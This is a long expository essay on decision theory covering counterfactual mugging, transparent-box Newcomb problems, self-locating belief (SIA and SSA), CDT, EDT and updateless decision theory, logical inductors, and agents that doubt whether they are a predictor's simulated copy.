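An agent committed to one-boxing never sees an empty box, so the state with that input has a frequency of zero. Every act in that state therefore scores zero, and any response passes the test.

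The probability the agent should assign to being a copy depends on how many copies the Predictor runs. If the Predictor always runs two copies, one for each display, an agent that knows this but hasn't looked at the boxes should assign 2/3. Suppose instead that the Predictor picks the first display at random and runs a second copy, with the other display, only when the first copy's choice conflicts with what it was shown. For a committed one-boxer that hasn't looked yet, SIA then gives 3/5, while SSA with a reference class of all the copies and the real agent gives 7/12. Once the agent sees a full box, both rules give 1/2. These differences hardly matter when the prize is a million dollars, but they can matter when it is smaller.

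### Counterfactual mugging and the size of the prize

In counterfactual mugging, the Predictor asks the real agent for $100 after tails and asks the copy after heads. Each request has a probability of one half, so by SIA an agent that hears one is the copy with probability one half. If it is the copy, paying earns the real agent $10,000. Otherwise, paying costs $100:

1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = $4,950

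That is also the ex ante advantage of a policy of paying. If the agent pays with probability q, its expected payoff is 4,950q, which always rises with q, so paying with certainty is the only policy the agent would have no reason to change.

SSA can give a different answer, depending on the reference class. Suppose the class includes both the real agent and the copy, whatever input they have. After heads there are two members, and only the copy hears a request. After tails the real agent is the only member and does hear one. The probability of heads, given a request, is then

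(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

The agent is less likely to be the copy because an observer in a heads world might have been the real agent, who hears no request. Paying is still better, by 1/3 × 10,000 − 2/3 × 100, or about $3,267.

Now suppose the prize is only $150:

SIA: 1/2 × 150 − 1/2 × 100 = $25

SSA with the wide class: 1/3 × 150 − 2/3 × 100 ≈ −$16.67

The agent with SIA beliefs pays. The agent with wide SSA beliefs refuses, although a policy of paying is worth $25 on average. With SIA beliefs, the agent pays whenever the prize is above $100, but with wide SSA beliefs it pays only when the prize is above $200. These results are the same under CDT and EDT because each world contains only one request for money, so the agent's choice isn't evidence about any other choice. If the reference class includes only those who hear the request, SSA gives the same probability as SIA,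 one half.

So the agent is guaranteed to choose the best policy only if it doubts the report of tails to the right degree. The original prize of $10,000 is so large that the agent can choose the best policy even with the wrong degree of doubt.

### Bad policies that endorse themselves

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false, because a policy can endorse itself without being optimal. For example, suppose the driver's payoffs change to 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for taking the second, and 2 for driving past both. The driver should then drive past both.

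But a driver whose policy is always to exit knows that any intersection he reaches is the first, because he never gets any farther. If he drove on, he would reach the second intersection, follow his policy and exit there for a payoff of 0. Exiting now is worth 1, so he exits. His reasoning is fine given what he expects of himself, but he gets only half the payoff he could have had.

If he continues with probability c at each intersection, his expected payoff is 1 − c + 2c². Under CDT with SIA, only the effect of small changes in c matters. A small increase from c = 0 lowers the payoff, so a driver with that policy has no reason to change it. The same is true at c = 1/4, where the slope is zero, even though the payoff of 0.875 is the lowest of any policy.

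The same thing happens to Dorothea, the bank robber with an indecisive twin. Cooper and colleagues find that CDT with SIA would accept always defecting, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, or cooperating with a probability of about 0.88. The third is the best policy available to her, and the second is the worst. Another example is always taking Right in Bomb when the Predictor has shown the simulation a bomb. In the original transparent-box problem and counterfactual mugging, the slope is positive throughout, so doubting agents don't face this difficulty.

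A second copy can introduce it. Suppose that after heads, the Predictor asks two copies for $100 and gives the real agent $10,000 only if both pay. An agent that always refuses expects the other copy to refuse. Paying would achieve nothing if the agent is a copy and would cost $100 if it is real, so it refuses. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, and an agent that expects to follow it will also choose to pay. A CDT agent with SIA beliefs could end up with either policy, and the theory does not determine which one it should expect to follow.

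The Dutch book in Korzukhin (2020), *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, exploits a related weakness. Korzukhin argues that CDT goes wrong by letting the value of outcomes the agent knows to be impossible affect its choice. The driver who always exits does something similar when he decides against driving on because of what would happen at an intersection he never reaches.

Readers of Taylor's post discussed why anyone should prefer the optimal policy to other self-endorsing policies. Citing its higher ex ante payoff is circular if the question is why policies should be judged ex ante. One reader argued instead that an agent with the optimal policy would not want to modify itself or hide future evidence from itself.

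### Evidential decision theory with a narrow reference class

In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld proved a companion result for EDT. The result uses SSA with the narrowest reference class, which contains only positions that share the agent's current input.

On receiving input o, the agent supposes that it responds to o with act a wherever that input occurs, and that its responses to other inputs stay the same. Let h be a complete history of the process, and n(o, h) the number of times o occurs in it. The probability of being at one particular occurrence of o in h is

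P(h | a) / [P(o | a) × n(o, h)]

where P(o | a) is the probability that o occurs at least once. To find the expected payoff, the agent multiplies this by the utility of h and adds up every occurrence in every history. There are n(o, h) occurrences in h, so that number cancels. P(o | a) doesn't depend on a, because the agent can't respond to an input before receiving it. Histories in which o never occurs don't depend on a either. The act that EDT prefers is therefore the one with the highest ex ante payoff, given the agent's responses to other inputs.

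One reader asked whether dividing the probability among occurrences and then adding it back up had any significance, since it cancels out. Oesterheld agreed that it was mathematically pointless and said it was there only because people usually expect EDT to come with self-locating beliefs.

EDT failed in the transparent-box problem because the agent was certain that the million was real. Under the narrow version of SSA, the agent is no longer certain. Its copy sees a full box in every history, so seeing one doesn't rule out any history. The agent's expected payoff is the same as before it looked, so it one-boxes. It also pays in counterfactual mugging, because either it or its copy hears the request whichever way the coin lands.

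This form of EDT avoids some of CDT's traps because it changes its response together at all positions with the same input. The driver in the last example compares exiting at both intersections with continuing at both, and continues for a payoff of 2. In counterfactual mugging with two copies, the agent treats its own payment as determining the other copy's choice, so it pays. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) lists this pairing as one of two natural alternatives to ex ante optimality for decision problems with memory loss.

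An agent that doubts its input still can't coordinate its responses to different inputs. Suppose that in the transparent-box problem the Predictor shows a full box to one copy and an empty box to another, and fills the real box only if both copies take just the large one. An agent that always takes both boxes earns $1,000. Changing only its response to a full box achieves nothing, because the other copy would still take both. Changing only its response to an empty box also can't get the real box filled, and might lose the agent $1,000. Both forms of the doubting response can therefore leave the agent with $1,000, although one-boxing on both inputs would earn it $1,000,000. UDT1.1 avoids this by comparing whole policies.

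### Evidential blackmail

EDT agents have a reputation for paying to avoid bad news, and evidential blackmail exploits this tendency. Suppose an agent hears a rumor that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A blackmailer finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether the agent would pay a demand for $1,000. The blackmailer truthfully explains that it sends the demand only if either the house has termites or the agent will pay, but not both.

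An EDT agent that receives the demand and trusts it concludes that the house is fine if it pays and infested if it refuses, so it pays, even though paying doesn't remove any termites. The blackmailer therefore sends it a demand whenever the house is fine. A policy of refusing would save the agent that money without making termites more likely.

Treutlein argues that not knowing whether it is the blackmailer's simulation puts an agent in a more impartial position and makes its reasoning "more updateless". If the blackmailer always shows the demand to a copy, someone sees the demand whether or not the house has termites. An EDT agent with the narrow version of SSA therefore leaves the probability of termites at its prior value, whatever it decides to do. Paying is no longer evidence that the house is free of termites, so the agent refuses.

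An EDT agent with SIA beliefs does worse. Suppose the prior probability of termites is 1%. If the agent pays, two observers see the demand when the house is fine and only the copy sees it when the house has termites, so SIA lowers the probability of termites to about 0.5%. If the agent refuses, two observers see the demand when there are termites, and the probability rises to almost 2%. That difference is worth nearly $15,000 to the agent, so it pays the $1,000. This is the mismatch Briggs warned about, since the agent lets its act influence how many observers there are and also weights each world by that number.

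### Different inputs that look alike

Oesterheld's result assumes that the agent's response to one input gives it no evidence about its responses to others. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a case where this assumption is hard to accept.

Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and forgets the first waking. One fair coin makes her Monday room white or black. On Tuesday a second fair coin either gives her a grey room or a room of the opposite color to Monday's. Before the experiment, someone offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands on grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can buy another bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite". Her gains from accepting everything are:

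| Monday's room | Tuesday's room | First bet | Bets in white or black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

The first bet is favorable in advance, so everyone accepts it. Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three of the four possibilities include exactly one awakening in a white room, so halfers and thirders both give each of those three a probability of 1/3. The probability that the second coin landed on "opposite" is therefore 2/3. A CDT agent expects the bet to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22, less than its price, so it refuses.

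An EDT agent notices that the white and black rooms are interchangeable as far as the bets are concerned. If she buys in the white room, she almost certainly buys in the black room too. Her expected gain is then

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

She accepts, and for the same reason she accepts in a black room. She loses 2 however the coins land.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased sample. In the white room, Beauty counts the profit from her black-room purchase as a reason to buy the white-room bet. But she leaves out the one case where a black-room purchase loses money, when Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, because being in a white room rules it out.

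Beauty could avoid the Dutch book by refusing to treat her white-room choice as evidence about her black-room choice. Conitzer thinks this would be unreasonable. If we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. Beauty's refusal might be reasonable if a brain scan had shown that separate parts of her brain make decisions in white and black rooms, but the scan could equally well show that color has no influence on her decisions. The Dutch book also works if she is only 99% confident that she would choose alike. The bookmaker doesn't need to know more than Beauty does, since he could sleep when she does and take the same drug.

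Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss, in which he replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who wake in separate rooms and share a bank account. They accept the same losing bets as she does. He is more cautious about this version because it is less clear that a guaranteed loss by two people makes either of them irrational. He notes that his argument doesn't apply when an act is evidence about something in the environment, such as a demon's decision, instead of about the agent's other choices.

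Together with Hitchcock's, Briggs's and Korzukhin's arguments, this means that every combination of CDT or EDT with halfing or thirding is open to some Dutch book. An agent that chooses its policy in advance would refuse the bets in the white and black rooms, because always accepting them loses an average of 1/2 × 24 − 1/2 × 18 = 3.

Oesterheld acknowledged Conitzer's example and suggested that an agent should identify with everything whose behavior is perfectly correlated with its own. Beauty in a white room would then count the black room among the places she might be. If she also kept the prior probability of each possibility, she would calculate the same loss of 3 and refuse. But to do this she has to set aside the color of the room she sees, which is very close to not updating on it at all.

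## Which inputs an agent can still rely on, 2018 to 2026

A Predictor that lies to a simulated copy of the agent about one thing may leave the rest of the copy's input unchanged. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a 2018 forum post, works out which parts of the input the agent can safely update on in that case, and which it should handle by choosing a policy.

### A clue about the coin

The post replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with two bits. The first, the auxiliary bit, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second matches it 75% of the time. If the second bit is 0, the Predictor asks the agent for $1. If the second bit is 1, the Predictor gives the agent $2, but only if the agent would have paid the $1 if the bit had been 0. The agent may look at the auxiliary bit beforehand.

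An agent that ignores the auxiliary bit and always pays earns an average of

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50

It can do better by looking. After an auxiliary 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25. After an auxiliary 0, it is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.25. The agent should therefore pay only after an auxiliary 1, which earns

0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 0 = $0.625

This works only if the copy sees the same auxiliary bit as the real agent. Suppose instead that the Predictor always shows the copy an auxiliary 0. Or suppose it makes up an auxiliary bit to go with its false report that the second bit is 0, so that the copy sees an auxiliary 0 three times out of four. The average earnings are then quite different:

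| The agent pays | Copy sees the real auxiliary bit | Copy always sees 0 | Copy sees a made-up bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Only after an auxiliary 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 | $0.125 |
| Only after an auxiliary 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 | $0.375 |
| Never | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the copy always sees a 0, an agent that updates on the auxiliary bit before choosing its policy earns nothing. When it sees a 1, it knows its answer doesn't affect the prize, so it refuses. When it sees a 0, it thinks the second bit is probably 0 too, and it refuses again. An agent that chooses its policy before looking pays only after a 0 and earns $0.625. With a made-up bit, the best policy is to pay every time, so looking at the bit doesn't help.

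The general rule is to update on everything that the Predictor leaves unchanged for the copy, and to choose a policy for the rest. Let x be the information that stays the same and y the outcome that the Predictor may misreport. After seeing x, the agent picks a policy π for responding to whatever it then learns about y. If the payoff depends only on y and π, then

Σ P(x) · max E[u(y, π) | x] ≥ max Σ P(x) · E[u(y, π) | x]

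where each maximum is over the possible policies π. The left side is what the agent earns on average by looking at x first, and the right side is what it earns by choosing without looking. The proof is short. An agent that has seen x can still pick the policy it would have picked without looking, and it switches only if another policy is better. This is the usual proof that free information can't hurt, with policies in place of acts. It breaks down if the Predictor changes x for the copy, because the payoff after one value of x then depends on how the agent responds to another.

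A CDT agent with SIA beliefs gets the same answers by doubting its input. Suppose the copy sees the real auxiliary bit, and the agent sees an auxiliary 1 followed by a request for money. An auxiliary 1 usually goes with a second bit of 1, so the agent is the copy with probability 3/4, and paying is worth 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 1 = $1.25. After an auxiliary 0, it is the copy with probability only 1/4, so it refuses. If the copy instead always sees an auxiliary 0, an agent that sees a 1 knows it is real and refuses, while one that sees a 0 is the copy with probability 4/7 and pays. Both this agent and one that chooses a policy need to know what the Predictor shows the copy.

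*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a similar example with a biased coin. Every possible bias is equally likely, and the Predictor tosses the coin several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. If that toss lands on the losing side, the Predictor asks for $10. Otherwise it pays $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10.

In one version, the Predictor considers only what the agent would do after the demonstration it actually saw. The agent should then use the demonstration to estimate the bias, and refuse to pay if the chance of losing is above 10/11. If every demonstration toss lands on the losing side, the chance passes 10/11 after ten tosses. In the other version, the Predictor averages over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen, and the agent should pay regardless of which one it saw.

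Demski and colleagues conclude that the agent should update on a piece of information exactly when the Predictor's hypothetical reasoning also updates on it. The second version is a little less clear-cut. If the Predictor weights each demonstration by its prior probability and the prize is only $15, the agent should refuse after three demonstration tosses in a row land on the losing side, but with a $100 prize the demonstration never matters.

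### False mathematics

When counterfactual mugging depends on a distant binary digit of pi, an agent that can't calculate the digit may as well treat it as a coin toss. But a copy that hears "the digit is 0" might be able to check it, which it usually can't do if it hears "the coin landed tails."

*Doubts about Updatelessness* examines this case using a logical inductor, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016 for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Many small programs called traders bet on the statements in a kind of market, and the market prices serve as probabilities. If the market runs long enough, the agent becomes nearly certain of the distant digit.

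The payoffs are the same as before, with the digit in place of the second bit. If the digit is really 0, a policy of paying is worth about −$1, so the agent refuses. If the digit is really 1, the same policy is worth about $2, because the real agent never has to pay. The copy hears that the digit is 0, calculates that it is 1, and can conclude that it is in a simulation. It pays, and the real agent collects the $2. According to the post, this is the best outcome, because the agent earns money when the prize is real and gives up none for the sake of an impossible world.

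To prevent this, the Predictor has to corrupt the copy's calculation as well as its input. The post argues that this is very hard to do consistently with a logical inductor, because its traders calculate the digit in so many ways. Some use well-known methods, and others use methods that nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted data, some estimate the digit by random sampling, and some constantly check themselves for errors. To fool them all, the Predictor would have to falsify other mathematics connected to the digit, then whatever is connected to that, and eventually all of mathematics. Some false suppositions also don't make sense for a given agent. For example, if an agent chooses its policy using a standard way of factoring matrices, nobody can say what it would choose if matrices had no such factors.

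A less thorough Predictor could change only the most obvious calculations of the digit and see what the copy does. An agent that understood the method could then modify itself in advance to pay whenever it found signs of tampering. This would work only if the Predictor simulated the modified agent. If the Predictor also imagined the agent learning the false digit before the game and modifying itself to refuse, the agent would get nothing.

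The post compares two agents facing this Predictor when the digit is really 1. Most of the first agent's traders calculate the digit in obscure ways that the Predictor overlooks, so the agent's copy still believes the digit is 1 and pays. Most of the second agent's traders use methods that the Predictor knows how to alter, so its copy believes the digit is 0 and refuses. Only the first agent gets the money, although both know the real digit equally well.

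The post concludes that such a problem is unfair because it rewards an agent's "ritual of cognition" (Yudkowsky's phrase) instead of its actions. In Demski and colleagues' examples, a problem can fairly penalize agents for walking east, since any agent could walk another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

The complaint seems right for this Predictor. In all the earlier problems, the payoff depended only on the world and the policy, but these two agents could respond the same way to every input and still earn different amounts, so neither can secure the money by choosing a better policy. The post also compares the tampered copy to a version of you that is convinced the moon is about to hit the Earth. If someone made decisions based on what that version would do, you probably couldn't control the result.

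One response, suggested by Demski and colleagues, is to widen the definition of an input and count an agent's complete set of beliefs as its observation. A policy then assigns an act to every possible state of belief, including those produced by tampering. But the agent needs probabilities for its own future beliefs, which a logical inductor has trouble providing. At any given time it assigns probabilities to a finite number of statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be much longer than any of those statements. Sam Eisenstat has devised an unpublished way around this size problem, but Demski and colleagues think a satisfactory updateless agent would have to meet further conditions, which they can so far only conjecture.

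### A mugging that fools nobody

A reader replied to *Doubts about Updatelessness* that counterfactual mugging doesn't require spoofing. In the reader's example, nobody can learn anything in 10⁵ steps of computation about whether the 10¹⁰th digit of pi is odd or even, but anyone can calculate it in 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The agent and the Predictor both start with only 10⁵ steps. The Predictor estimates the probability p that the agent will hand over $1 later if the digit turns out to be odd.

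Later, everyone has 10¹⁰⁰ steps and calculates the digit. If it is even, the Predictor pays the agent $10 with probability p. If it is odd, the agent may pay the Predictor $1. If the agent would pay with probability q and the Predictor estimates this correctly, the agent's expected payoff at the start is

0.5 × 10q − 0.5 × q = 4.5q

The best policy is therefore to pay every time, which is worth $4.50. The problem still counts as a spoofed-input problem by the payoff test, because the prize for an even digit depends on what the agent would do after finding an odd one. But nobody hears anything false, and the Predictor doesn't tamper with anyone's calculation.

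This limits the post's conclusion. The charge of unfairness is convincing against a Predictor that rewrites an agent's arithmetic, but this Predictor only estimates what the agent will do, so an agent can get the $10 by being one that pays.

The doubting response doesn't help here. The Predictor runs no copy, so an agent that finds an odd digit has no false position to consider. The agent also has reason to think it isn't part of the Predictor's forecast, because it has just done a calculation that the Predictor had no time to run. CDT and EDT agents therefore both refuse, as they do in the original problem when they trust the report of tails.

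### Choosing a policy early

To do well in the reader's example, an agent has to choose its policy before it learns the digit, or act as if it had. An earlier post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, describes a way to do this with a logical inductor. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the inductor's early beliefs to choose a policy for acting on the beliefs it will reach after a much longer run. The agent can use everything it eventually learns, but only in the way it chose when it knew less.

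This agent pays in a counterfactual mugging if the digit is too hard for the early stage to calculate. If the early stage can calculate it, the agent behaves like one that has already updated. Stopping earlier makes the agent updateless about more facts, but it also makes its early beliefs less reliable and forces it to take stranger possibilities seriously. The post offers no principled way to choose the stopping point and describes the method as a dirty trick.

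The early stage may have to work without some very basic facts. In one of the post's examples, a designer creates an agent only after predicting that it will plant flowers. Planting them is bad for the agent, but never having existed would be worse. The method leads the agent to plant flowers only if the early stage doesn't yet have the information that the agent exists. If the designer has built facts about the agent into its starting beliefs, the early stage can deduce that the agent exists, and the agent no longer has a reason to plant anything.

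An agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. An ideal updateless agent has no need to avoid information, because it can look at a fact and still follow the policy it would have chosen without it. The difficulty arises for agents that must start acting before they have thought through every policy. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's early beliefs "terrible", and a logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything.

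### Letting the prior change

An updateless agent relies on its prior beliefs permanently, so it needs some way to recover if they are bad. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers an agent whose prior leaves out a possibility. Its example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or keep going ("dare"). Alice faces an opponent who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. If she will dare whatever happens, the opponent's best move is to swerve, so she commits to daring.

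Then the opponent dares, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some opponents are crazy and will dare no matter what she does. Her payoff is −10 for a crash and −1 for swerving. If the prior probability of a crazy opponent is c, always daring has an expected payoff of −10c, so swerving is better when c is above 10%.

An "open-minded" updateless agent asks what prior it should have started with if it had known of this possibility, then follows the best policy under that prior. If Alice gives crazy and normal opponents equal prior probabilities, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. Seeing the opponent dare has only added a possibility to her prior, and she hasn't taken it as evidence that a crazy opponent is more likely.

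A normal opponent can exploit this by daring so that Alice thinks of crazy opponents. She could refuse to reconsider whenever that would make her exploitable, but then she would crash into an opponent who really was crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from exploitation, and they prefer optimality. That seems reasonable if crazy opponents are common enough to worry about, but it means that even an agent that never updates can lose out because of what someone chooses to show it.

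Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) raises a problem for agents that have thought of every possibility. Suppose the Predictor comes back every week to ask for another $100, each time because of the same coin toss. If the toss had gone the other way, the Predictor would have paid $10,000 every week to an agent that would have kept paying. By the original probabilities, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many readers to lose patience with paying after a while, and sooner if the Predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

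Demski also imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance of ending up in a world run by lizards. The lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in all other situations. An updateless agent with this prior refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging even after it sees that it is on Earth, because the lizards' reward still counts in its calculation. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior is likely to include possibilities like this.

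Demski proposes a remedy called Eventual Learning, in which the agent uses a prior that lags behind its evidence. The agent is updateless about recent facts but eventually updates on every fact. It would stop paying for the old coin toss, though Demski wants it to keep paying for new ones. Eventual Learning depends only on how long ago the agent learned something, unlike the rule for the auxiliary bit, which depends on what the Predictor changes for the copy. The agent therefore gives up some money, judged by its original prior, and Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

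Demski considers the objection that an agent that expects to update later will want to modify itself so that it doesn't. He replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would want to stay as it was either. In a 2025 paper, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved that a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if a policy's payoff depends only on its outward behavior. The proof is simple, because any self-modifying policy has the same outward behavior as some policy without self-modification, and so can't earn more. But Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying, since it assumes an agent that can choose its whole policy in one calculation. It also doesn't show that the agent's prior was any good to begin with.

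*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) offers a compromise and illustrates it with a machine that is unsure what people value. People want either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the machine will soon find out which. Making the right thing is worth 100 if people want rainbows and 90 if they want puppies. Finding out and then making the right thing is worth 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies, so an updateless machine acts on what it learns.

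The result changes if people care as much about the hypothetical world as about their own, so that people who want rainbows also want them made in the world where people want puppies, and vice versa. Always making rainbows is then worth 100, always making puppies is worth 90, and making what people want in each world is still worth 95. The updateless machine therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

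Demski proposes treating the choice of policy as a bargain between the two hypotheses. If they reach no agreement, the machine does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise, it chooses the policy with the largest product of the hypotheses' gains over that default, which is John Nash's standard solution to bargaining problems. Here, making one more rainbow means making one fewer puppy, so neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, and the machine goes on making whatever people turn out to want. One reader pointed out that two losses also have a positive product, so the formula must also rule out policies that leave both hypotheses worse off.

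Another reader thought the original updateless choice was correct, arguing that if people care about both worlds equally, the machine should make rainbows everywhere because they are worth more. Demski answered that people want the machine to serve their true values, whichever those are, and that always making rainbows would be a catastrophe if they turned out to want puppies. Schwarz and the defenders of updateless choice disagree in much the same way about the full transparent box.

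In counterfactual mugging, the outcome of the bargaining depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, the tails hypothesis only loses by paying, so the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both results of the toss, the agent pays because paying raises that hypothesis's expected value by $4,950. So someone still has to decide which facts the agent should be updateless about, here by choosing how to divide the prior. Demski's proposal has another limitation when two hypotheses have exactly opposed interests. Neither can gain unless the other loses, so the product of the gains is never above zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer even a policy that would benefit every other hypothesis.

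## Where doubting one's input falls short, 2012 to 2026

An agent that doubts its input updates on everything it sees, so it doesn't have to decide which facts to ignore. It makes a sacrifice because it might be the copy, whose choice determines what the real agent gets. But that possibility is a reason to sacrifice only if the copy cares what the real agent gets. Readers of *Omega lies* noticed in 2012 that a copy might care about its own winnings or survival instead.

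### What the copy wants

Suppose a CDT agent facing the opaque box gives itself a 50% chance of being the copy. It cares only about money it receives itself, and the Predictor switches the copy off once the copy has chosen. If the agent is the copy, it gets nothing either way. If it's real, taking both boxes gets it an extra $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $500 in expectation, so the agent still takes both boxes despite doubting that it's real.

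Very little concern for the real agent would be enough to change it. Let k be how much the copy values a dollar for the real agent, as a fraction of how much the real agent values it. One-boxing is better when

0.5 × 1,000,000k > 0.5 × 1,000

which means k is above 1/1,000. In counterfactual mugging the threshold is 1/100, because paying costs $100 and can earn the real agent $10,000. So a slightly generous agent does well. But a completely selfish agent isn't making a mistake in reasoning, and decision theorists usually take an agent's preferences as given.

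EDT's recommendations also depend on the copy's aims. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* points out that EDT with the narrow version of SSA is sure to favor the best policy only if the agent cares equally about the payoffs of everyone in its position. A selfish agent of this kind still one-boxes in the transparent-box problem. If it takes only the large box on seeing it full, the real agent and the copy both see a full box and only the real one gets the million, so its expected payoff is $500,000. If it takes both boxes, only the copy ever sees a full box, and the copy gets nothing. But the selfish agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, because paying costs it $100 if it's real and gains it nothing if it's the copy.

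Selfish twins are a harder case for CDT. In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner wants money only for itself. A prisoner who doesn't know which twin it is can still work out that taking the $1,000 makes it $1,000 richer either way. This doubt therefore gives a selfish CDT agent no reason to cooperate, even with a perfect twin.

Each twin may also know which one it is, for example because one has red shoes and the other blue. The difference in shoe color probably won't stop them from choosing alike. Cooper and colleagues use this example to show that CDT can miss the best policy if the agent considers only positions that share its own input.

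A Predictor could also change the copy's goal. Suppose it knows that the agent always does whatever best serves its goal. It might run a copy that wants the real agent to get as little as possible, and predict that the real agent will do the opposite of what the copy does. A CDT agent that wants the real agent to have money can then tell that it isn't the copy, so it takes both boxes. Doubt would help only if the agent couldn't tell what its own goal was, or if the Predictor didn't change the copy's goal.

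### Which run counts as "you"

One reply is that selfishness of this kind doesn't make sense. David Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), imagines being one of many short branches of a simulation. The simulators will end all of them except one, which they'll merge back into a longer simulation. Matolcsi wouldn't mind being in a branch that ends, because the surviving branch is "basically" him with different memories of the last few hours. He compares the loss to forgetting a drunken party. He thinks a person can coherently care more about beings who are more like them, which would include copies, but he finds it hard to make sense of caring about "this me" and not the others.

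Some defenders of functional decision theory go further and think that an algorithm makes the choice, and that the person and the copy are two places where it runs. On this view, it is a mistake to ask which of two identical runs is really you, because both are. The algorithm can also be much smaller than a whole mind. A person's way of settling a simple choice about money might run inside a Predictor that couldn't reproduce the rest of the person, and it might run in both twins even if their shoes are different colors.

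Cooper and colleagues distinguish this view, which treats the agent as the algorithm, from doubt about being a copy. A doubting agent influences either its physical choice or the prediction, but not both. If the agent is the algorithm, it influences both, so it doesn't need to doubt whether it is a copy. This view solves the problem of the twins, but it gives up the ordinary idea of causation that made the doubting response attractive to causal decision theorists.

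It also leaves a difficulty in counterfactual mugging. After heads, the copy hears the same request the real agent would have heard after tails, but the person who receives the $10,000 never hears a request. If "you" means everyone with your present experiences, that person isn't you, so a selfish copy still has no reason to pay. It would have one only if "you" included everyone who developed from the person before the toss. People usually think about their own futures that way, but this broader meaning doesn't follow from the argument about identical runs.

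### Predictors that run no copy

Doubt is also harder to justify when the Predictor forecasts the choice without running anything that resembles the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway. They argue that if something is certain to act exactly as the agent does, it may not matter what it's made of or how it works.

To see how far this idea can go, they define a "dependant" as anything whose behavior depends on the agent's policy. A dependence function, F, describes the connection. When there are two acts and the agent chooses the first with probability p, F(p) is the probability that the dependant does its version of that act. For the real agent F(p) = p. For the 75% Predictor,

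F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

because it fills the box with probability 0.75 for a committed one-boxer and 0.25 for a committed two-boxer.

Some predictions can be rewritten as simulations. The Predictor would observe N independent samples of the agent's act and choose its response based on them, perhaps partly at random. Cooper and colleagues prove that N samples can reproduce F exactly when F is a polynomial of degree at most N in the probabilities of the agent's acts, with no negative coefficients.

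Theodora, the indecisive bank robber, seems to fail this test, because her function contains a minus sign:

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

But if q = 1 − p is the probability that Dorothea defects, the same function can be written as

F(p) = (5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²q + (1/2)pq² + (1/6)q³

Each term now corresponds to a possible result of running Dorothea three times. All three cooperate with probability p³, exactly two cooperate with probability 3p²q, and so on. The coefficients come from the majority vote that gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is a copy.

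Her choice then depends on how often one vote matters. Dorothea gains 3 if Theodora cooperates both times, and she gains 2 by defecting herself. A simulated Dorothea can change the majority only if the other two disagree, which has a probability of 2pq. Changing it raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on that occasion from 1/6 to 5/6, a gain of 2/3, and this helps only if she also cooperates on the other occasion. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

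6/7 × 3 × (2/3) × 2pq × F(p) − 1/7 × 2

If Dorothea always cooperates, the other two votes never differ, so she can gain by defecting. She does best by cooperating about 88% of the time, which earns her 2.19 on average, compared with about 2.08 for either always cooperating or always defecting.

Nothing in the story determines whether Dorothea's credence in being a copy should be 6/7. She could suppose that Theodora runs a fourth copy each time and ignores it. Her credence would then rise to 8/9, but she would still endorse the same policies.

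Sampling can't reproduce every polynomial. For example, suppose a Predictor is certain to fill the box for someone who decides by tossing a fair coin and never fills it for anyone whose choice is certain, so that

F(p) = 4p(1 − p)

However many samples the Predictor takes, the coin-tosser's will sometimes all match, just like those of a committed one-boxer or two-boxer. A Predictor that relied on samples would have to leave the box empty whenever they all matched, so it couldn't be certain to fill the box for the coin-tosser.

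### Approximate copies

Cooper and colleagues give a second version of the bank robbers' story in which no finite number of simulations is enough. Dorothea now takes medication that has a 20% chance of confusing her, in which case she chooses at random. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she now cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

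F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1)
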